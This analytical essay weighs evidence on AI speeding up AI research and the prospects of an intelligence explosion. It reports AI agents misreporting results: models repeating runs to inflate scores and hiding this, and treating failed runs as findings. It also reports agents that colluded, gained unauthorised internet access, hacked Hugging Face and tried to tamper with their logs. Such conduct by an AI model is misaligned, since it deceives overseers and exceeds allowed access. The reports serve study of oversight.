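Forethought concludes that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It relies heavily on a judgement, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, that unlimited superhuman labour would surely speed up research more than tenfold and probably more than thirtyfold. It also says that values in this range make little difference early in an explosion. This somewhat understates the difference, since with 1,000 times the labour the formula gives a speedup of about 10 times at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, Forethought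 puts a 10–40% chance on effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

A note by METR researchers (2026) argues that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible. That is fair, but the evidence against a compute bottleneck is just as weak. Whether compute is a bottleneck depends mainly on how small an experiment can be and still predict what works in frontier models, and AI companies know far more about that than they have published.

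### Waiting for training runs

A laboratory with plenty of chips for experiments would still have to wait for each new model to train. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this wait would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time.

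Suppose software must double five times before research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, retraining must also take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling. The acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more when the acceleration would otherwise be fast. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software without retraining and 3.6 with it, so software has to improve about 12-fold instead of 6-fold for the same gain in speed. This assumes that developers can spread a training run over more chips at once without losing efficiency.

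Forethought also built a simple simulation, which starts when AI takes over all the research and software is doubling roughly every month. In the version with retraining, the developer uses half its compute to find better algorithms and half to keep training the model. The table shows the number of months until the equations reach infinity. These figures are useful only for comparing the cases.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
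|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delay is much longer here than in the first calculation because the simulation starts with long training runs when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. If automation came gradually, developers would probably have shortened their runs by then. A sudden jump to full automation would leave them with fast research but long training runs. So the more abruptly automation arrives, the more retraining slows later progress.

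The simulation also assumes that the model keeps the benefit of all its earlier training, which favors faster progress. Ege Erdil, who helped estimate r from computer chess, built a version in which developers must train each new model from scratch.

Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving a model they have already trained. They can give it better tools and instructions, fine-tune it on new tasks, or make it cheaper to run, and these changes can take effect in days. If every improvement were like this, the "no retraining" column would apply. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such improvements can go. A laboratory that relied on them alone would eventually reach the old model's limits, so the realistic figures probably lie between the columns.

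### Running out of human data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that better software needs less data, as well as less compute, to reach the same performance. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. This addresses the concern about the quantity of data well, but data quality is harder to keep improving.

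Much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and so far people have been the main source of that improvement. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best humans at a task, people have little left to teach it by example, and AI must produce the better examples itself.

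Developers already know some ways to generate training data with AI models. They can have a model attempt a problem many times, check the answers with a program, and train the model to use the successful methods more often. They can also let a model think about a problem for a long time, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Both methods use chips, so a shortage of data partly becomes a shortage of compute. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports guesses that generating data already takes around 20% of companies' research and development compute.

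AIs could also struggle to learn new inventions, a problem Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. If an AI invents an equally important replacement, the next model will have only a few write-ups to learn from, and current models need far more examples than people do to master a new idea. AIs doing research could therefore match humans on existing methods but do worse than them on methods that AIs had invented. Developers could generate thousands of worked examples of each new technique, but that would take time and chips.

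Forethought argues that these handicaps apply about equally at every stage, so each step takes longer than it otherwise would but is still shorter than the one before. If every doubling of software took 50% longer, the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate for a tenfold acceleration would become just over two years. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

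Much depends on the assumption that data problems slow every doubling equally. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so if data problems lengthened each successive doubling by a further 31%, the acceleration would disappear. Good data could well become harder to make as models move beyond what people have written. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that data will definitely slow an explosion, because AI needs it to master the process of researching new models in the first place. Davidson expects companies to solve the problem by spending money on it.

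### Quick checks and slow experiments

AI can make its own training data most easily where a program can check the quality of the work. This favours AI research over most other fields, since an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the result improved. But some parts of AI research are much easier to check than others. Testing whether a program runs faster takes minutes, while testing a new network design may take a large training run.

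Cunningham and colleagues think this could produce a burst of rapid growth that then stalls. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that part free, training would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Progress could be very fast for a while, but would then depend entirely on improving the other part.

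In biology, testing an idea can require growing cells or following patients for years. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) suggests that the most advanced AI might speed up cognitive work, such as interpreting results, by at most about 100 times. If half of a project's time goes on physical experiments that AI cannot shorten, speeding up the other half 100-fold makes the whole project just under twice as fast. The arithmetic is the same as for an elasticity of 0.5.

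For many ordinary jobs, AI mainly lacks examples of how people do them. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would produce about 300 years of experience of a job. That would be plenty for an AI that learned as efficiently as a person. However, many companies would hesitate to share records of how their business works. Such recordings could teach an AI to run a clinical trial, but the trial would still take as long as the disease takes to respond to treatment.

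## Limits from research tasks that AI cannot do

A research task that only people can do limits how much AI can speed up a project, just as a clinical trial that nobody can speed up does. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI learns to do nine weeks of the work instantly. The remaining week of work still needs a person, so the project takes one week, and making the AI even faster wouldn't shorten it. In general, if people still have to do a share s of the original work at their old pace, the project can go at most 1/s times as fast.

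The ceiling on research speed rises slowly at first as AI automates more of the work, then very quickly. Automating half the work can at most double the speed. Going from 98% to 99% also doubles the ceiling, from 50 times the original speed to 100, because it halves the work left for people. A laboratory could therefore gain only modest speed from automating most of its research, then speed up enormously as AI took over the last few per cent. The actual gain also depends on how fast the AI works. If it does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people did, the whole project goes only 5.3 times as fast.

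Chan and colleagues think such tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough, and they cite theoretical work on software and hardware research together. But they say nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how tightly those tasks would constrain the rest.

### Two conditions for an explosion

The growth equation for a fully automated laboratory treats research effort as a single number, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and built a model that instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. In the model, people can do any task, but AI can do only some.

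Capability, written α, is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency determines the size of the AI workforce, X, measured as the number of human researchers who would do the same amount of work. If there are L human researchers, and they concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, total research effort is

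R = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

This resembles the formula for trading off labour against experimental compute, except that the weights shift from people to AI as AI takes over more tasks. The parameter σ describes how easily a laboratory can make up for too little work on one task by doing more of another. It lies between 0 and 1, so the tasks are complements. Once α exceeds X/(L + X), people contribute more by helping with the automated tasks again, and R is L + X.

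However large the AI workforce becomes, R can't exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)). If σ is 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated is the familiar tenfold. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which lets a laboratory compensate to some extent, for example by having AI test many more versions of an idea for each decision a person makes. The ceiling is then about 370-fold. With that value of σ, the formula gives these multiples of what the human researchers could do alone:

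| AI workforce, relative to human | Half of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3× | 11× | 11× |
| 1,000 times | 5.8× | 210× | 960× |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.9× | 360× | 92,000× |
| Unlimited | 5.9× | 370× | 134,000× |

A laboratory that has automated half its tasks gains almost nothing by going from a thousand AI researchers per person to a million. Automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% doesn't help either if the laboratory has only ten AI researchers per person, because it has to spread the same chips across more work.

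An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that must exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the number of times the AI workforce doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. The lower of the two eventually determines the pace of progress. The efficiency returns equal λη/β and the capability returns equal λμ/((1−σ)β), where λ and β have the same meaning as in the growth equation. A 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%.

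In the model, people always do some share of the tasks, but research can still accelerate without limit if that share shrinks fast enough.

### Turning time horizons into an automated share

Nobody can measure α directly, because there is no complete list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli estimates how fast it grows from time horizons, using three main assumptions. The first is that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The second is that tasks count in proportion to the hours they take, so one ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks. The third is that, above a certain length, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k).

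Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−k), of the work people still do. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the 96 METR tasks with measured human times, which makes the fraction about 60%. If people still did half the work, three doublings would reduce their share to about 3%.

Some of the growth in horizons comes from bigger training runs, which would not be available in a software explosion. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. Horizons have recently doubled every 131 days, so software alone would double them about every 285 days. That would cut the human share by roughly two thirds a year and raise the ceiling on research nearly 20-fold, or about 4.3 doublings. Over a comparable period, research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 4.3 by 1.24 gives capability returns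 of about 3.45, well above the threshold.

Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, which gives returns of 1.07. In the model, lowering these returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion.

The 2.5-fold figure combines four estimates. The first, which gets half the weight, is based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. It implies a 3.2-fold gain a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, and on its own it would give returns of 1.36. The other three estimates measure the compute needed for training. One of them counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, which amounted to a 2.6-fold gain in eleven years, and on its own it would give returns of about 0.1. This estimate may deserve more than its one-sixth weight, since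 a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not rely on gains that depend on bigger training runs.

### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the six inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency improved too slowly. In 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but capability did not, and in the remaining 7%, neither did. The 95% interval for the capability returns was 0.60 to 8.22, so even the capability condition could fail.

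As Tadepalli points out, the 49% is a share of draws, not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the range the modeller chooses for each input and the weight they give each source. If a quantity's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, about half the draws will exceed it, whether the data are good or bad. The 49% also doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

The draws are more useful for finding out which inputs matter. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the model's outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws, so Tadepalli concludes that it is the likely bottleneck.

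I̶n̶p̶u̶t̶s̶ for capability may be weaker than this makes them look, however.

The estimate of k relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR built the task set to test models, so it may not reflect how researchers spend their time. Long tasks are expensive to time, so the set probably contains too few of them, which would make k too high. With the other inputs unchanged, the capability condition would fail only if k fell from 1.31 to below about 0.38. But that threshold assumes σ is 0.61, a value taken from a model of the whole economy because no estimate exists for AI research. If σ were 0, the condition would fail once k dropped below about 0.97, and Tadepalli's own range for k goes down to 0.52.

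Tasks can also be difficult for reasons other than length, as GPT-5's uneven results on two-hour tasks showed. If AI still cannot do some short but essential research tasks, longer time horizons will overstate how much of the work it has taken over.

The model leaves out the compute that laboratories need for experiments and training, so a shortage of chips could stop an explosion that is possible in the model. Other omissions could make an explosion look harder to achieve than it is. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as a more efficient worker on that task, so the model can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. The model also doesn't apply to a laboratory that has automated everything.

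### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has looked for tasks that AI still cannot do by giving models its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including research design, short research reports and the analysis of AI data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt at each task, with no human help. A score of 100% would mean that the work met every requirement Epoch AI sets for its staff. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

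Epoch AI tested six newer models in November and graded their work by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

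Even with an average of 82%, the automated share in Tadepalli's sense is zero if every task still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. The AI may still save a lot of time. If checking and fixing a piece of work takes a fifth as long as doing it from scratch, AI can make the person at most five times as fast.

Some mistakes are also hard to notice. Hong and colleagues describe an October task in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and someone who read only the results might have believed it.

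### Finding ideas and making them work

A different Epoch AI test required a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. That small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

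Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them. A laboratory using such agents would therefore have to check each claimed discovery, and the time this takes would limit how much it gains from running more agents.

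Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Carrying out an idea was evidently difficult too. The test covered only one technique, so researchers would need to repeat it on many others to learn how general the weakness is.

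Chan and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes a study in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research, but their work was less novel than people's and they still needed human guidance.

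AI can sometimes judge research well, however. Chan and colleagues also cite studies in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which ideas would work, and one in which it found better solutions to an AI safety problem. Choosing between existing ideas may be easier than thinking of a good one and noticing when the experiment has gone wrong. If so, people could let AI choose experiments well before they could leave a whole project to it.

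### Whether the gaps are closing

Most of these gaps are closing, some quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, partly because of better software around the model, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Although freelance projects are not AI research, they are a better guide to it than tests with short answers because clients judge them as finished work.

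Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The best average score on the test also rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, though two rounds a month apart are too few to establish a trend. If AI's work on many tasks is now at 80% or 90% of the required standard, a modest improvement could bring several of them up to that standard at about the same time.

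The slowest essential task limits how fast research can go, so progress on the average task can still mislead. The October models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at open-ended work, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, where developers have the fewest automatic checks to train on. If these open-ended tasks made up 5% of research, only humans could do them, and doing more of the other tasks could not compensate, research could still go up to 20 times as fast. At that speed, a laboratory with enough chips for its experiments would make ten years of progress in six months, though this would not be a self-sustaining explosion.

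### Human approval

A company could also keep some tasks for people after AI had learned to do them. It might require a researcher to approve large experiments, changes to the training process, or the use of a new model in research. The misleading reports in Epoch AI's test are one reason to do this. Chan and colleagues describe a more serious case. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

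Approval could slow an explosion a great deal. If a company spent two weeks reviewing each new model before letting it do research, it could complete at most 26 rounds of improvement a year, however fast its AI worked. The company could drop the review whenever it liked, though, while a limit such as poor debugging would last until its models improved. Reviews would also delay more progress as research sped up. At ten times today's speed, a two-week review would delay as much progress as now takes twenty weeks, and a company with a close rival would be under heavy pressure to shorten it.

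Reviewers could also keep their formal role but lose their influence. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to find and fix problems. A reviewer who no longer understands the work can approve it in minutes. Such a review neither slows the research nor makes it safer. Using AI to review other AI would save time, but nobody yet knows how to make such reviews reliable.

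## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Laboratories do not have to automate all their research before AI speeds them up. By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Companies and their staff also report much larger figures, such as AI writing 90% of the code or making researchers 12 times as productive. These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things:

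- The share of code written by AI counts lines of code or changes to a program, whatever their value.
- The share of research tasks done by AI counts pieces of work, such as building and running an experiment.
- The uplift to research labour is the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done. An uplift of 3 is as useful as having every researcher think, write, talk and code three times as fast.
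- The speed of overall progress is how fast the models themselves improve, which also depends on chips.

AI can write most of the code while speeding up overall progress only a little. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI now does 90% of that instantly and without mistakes. The same work takes 55% as long, so research labour is about 1.8 times as productive. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, software improves 1.8^0.5, or about 1.35, times as fast. If software accounts for half of overall progress and bigger training runs for the other half, overall progress is only 17% faster.

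### What the companies count

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Two months before the filing, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company credited Claude with a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products but said that its research was not yet going twice as fast as it would without AI. The code share has little room to rise, so it will barely reflect future gains.

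A more informative estimate, from Anthropic, is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it. Epoch AI found that models tend to overrate their own work, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise. Still, the 26% figure tells us little about how much AI speeds up research. If that work took no human time and AI didn't help with the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller because the supervised work still takes some human time, or larger because AI helps with much of the rest.

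*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so this does not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that researchers find the agents useful even at this success rate.

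The OpenAI figures also bear on the dispute over benchmarks and real work. Success on about half of two-to-four-hour tasks implies a time horizon of a few hours, far below the working week that GPT-6 Astra manages on benchmark tasks, but the growth rate looks similar. Under METR's formula for time horizons, with k = 1, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means the horizon grew 2.9 times as long, doubling about every four and a half months. On METR's benchmarks, it doubles every 131 days, or a little over four months. This counts somewhat against Naam's claim that the gap is widening, though the result depends on k and assumes that staff handed over the same mix of tasks in both months.

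### How much more researchers get done

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which it randomly chose the tasks on which open-source developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower. The slowdown is out of date because the models were much weaker than today's, but the trial still shows that experienced people can misjudge their own speed by a factor of roughly 1.5.

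Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly rising productivity gains from AI. In a survey of 16 of them about Claude Opus 4.6, estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times their productivity without it. For Mythos Preview, in April, the typical answer was about 4 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average was 12 times in informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

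Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid opinions by starting from code output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, because researchers used to spend about half their time coding. If AI helps only with code, then

uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83.

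The uplift comes out close to 2.8 whether or not extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking about results, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly. If code is a poor substitute, they will spend less time coding, so an 8-fold increase in code output means that AI has made coding enormously faster and freed many hours. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up produces the same 8-fold increase.

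The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Dividing 8 by a middle value of 1.83 lowers the uplift to about 2.1. People also use AI to produce code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa allowed for such problems and estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

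The same formula gives an uplift of 6.7 for the third quarter's 45-fold figure, or 5 after the correction for longer code. The 8-fold and 45-fold figures use different baselines, which may explain part of the difference. But it seems too fast for the uplift to more than double in one quarter, and a large increase in code that took little effort to write and adds little value is at least as likely an explanation. Code output was probably a better guide to the uplift when it had grown 8-fold than it is now.

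### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better evidence on overall progress than anyone else outside Anthropic. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

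Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

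The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa attributed this spread to different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so a return to a normal pace could have looked like an acceleration.

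Data on unreleased models makes a lasting speedup more plausible. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models the company never released. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the added models don't fit that explanation and that they raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

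METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. That fits with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in February, when he put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that AI had made it worthwhile to try ideas that used to take a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

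If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). For now, it does so mainly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is believable because a list of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to a competitor. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the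 redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR also disclosed reasons for caution about its own position. A team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

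The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at those tasks and much less at choosing what to research. Epoch AI similarly warned that the acceleration it found in 2024 may not have extended to work that is harder to verify.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

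Anthropic's view changed quickly. In April 2026 it described the speed-up as well below a factor of 2, and in August its public risk report still put it below 2. According to Brinsa, an unpublished version of the report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

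METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but concludes that they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had done so. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

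Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is reasonable, but METR's estimate does not quite establish it. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, including Anthropic's slow period, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above the average, a 1.9-fold acceleration would be only about 1.6-fold when measured against it. Anthropic's announcement is partly a forecast, so it isn't independent confirmation either.

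### What a doubling implies about research labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the speed of overall progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. She starts from METR's estimate and assumes that AI accounts for essentially all of the doubling.

The first step separates software from training compute. Cotra treats overall progress as growth in effective compute and assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so software must supply all the extra progress. If software used to contribute a share s of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, it must now improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 implies that s is between a half and two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all parts of AI development are counted. If training compute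 grows 5× a year, software would then have to improve 2.7 times as fast as before. The common estimate of threefold a year would give 3.5. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because of uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's part in it.

Next, Cotra estimates how much labour this faster software progress would require. Progress depends on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that each can partly replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 1). The speed of software progress then grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes a 4- to 9-fold uplift in labour.

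The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Suppose software that normally triples each year has been improving 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is then about 2.3 times as good as it would otherwise be. If each doubling of software makes progress 20% slower for the same effort, the laboratory needs about 1.7 times as much labour to keep up the pace, which raises the initial uplift of 2.5² = 6.25 to about 11. Cotra settles on roughly 10 and stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

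Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is not the same as employing ten times as many people, and hiring could probably never have achieved it.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimate, because Cotra's method magnifies any error in it. The table shows what the first two steps give for different versions of that estimate, assuming that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration and that software used to contribute half of overall progress.

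| Acceleration found by METR | Part due to AI | Software progress | Uplift to research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.08× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.7× |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 1.7× | 2.4× | 6× |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 2.5× | 4.0× | 16× |

An uplift of 2.7 is close to what Kwa inferred from code output, and 16 is above even the figures in the staff's own polls. Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 in those polls, but the agreement is weak support because the inputs are so uncertain. The polls may also reflect how much faster people do the tasks AI helps with, while the tasks it doesn't help with take up a growing share of their day.

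There is also no agreement on how much a given uplift in labour speeds up overall progress. Kwa guessed that an uplift of about 3.5 would double it. In April, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. Its staff were reporting an uplift of 4, which suggests that a doubling would take about 40. A laboratory could test these estimates by recording how often researchers wait for chips, training runs or each other.

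If labour and compute had equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour alone could never more than double the pace of research. Software progress could then reach 2.4 times its old pace only if Anthropic's compute for experiments had also grown unusually fast. So if METR's main estimate of 1.9 is right, a shortage of chips probably limits research less than these assumptions imply. The 1.4 estimate would be compatible with either view.

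### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research a great deal without the acceleration being self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when it would continue even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stayed fixed. Anthropic's acceleration happened while both were growing, so METR's finding cannot show that it is self-sustaining.

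The test multiplies three quantities: how much software improves when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. The first quantity is r in the growth equation.

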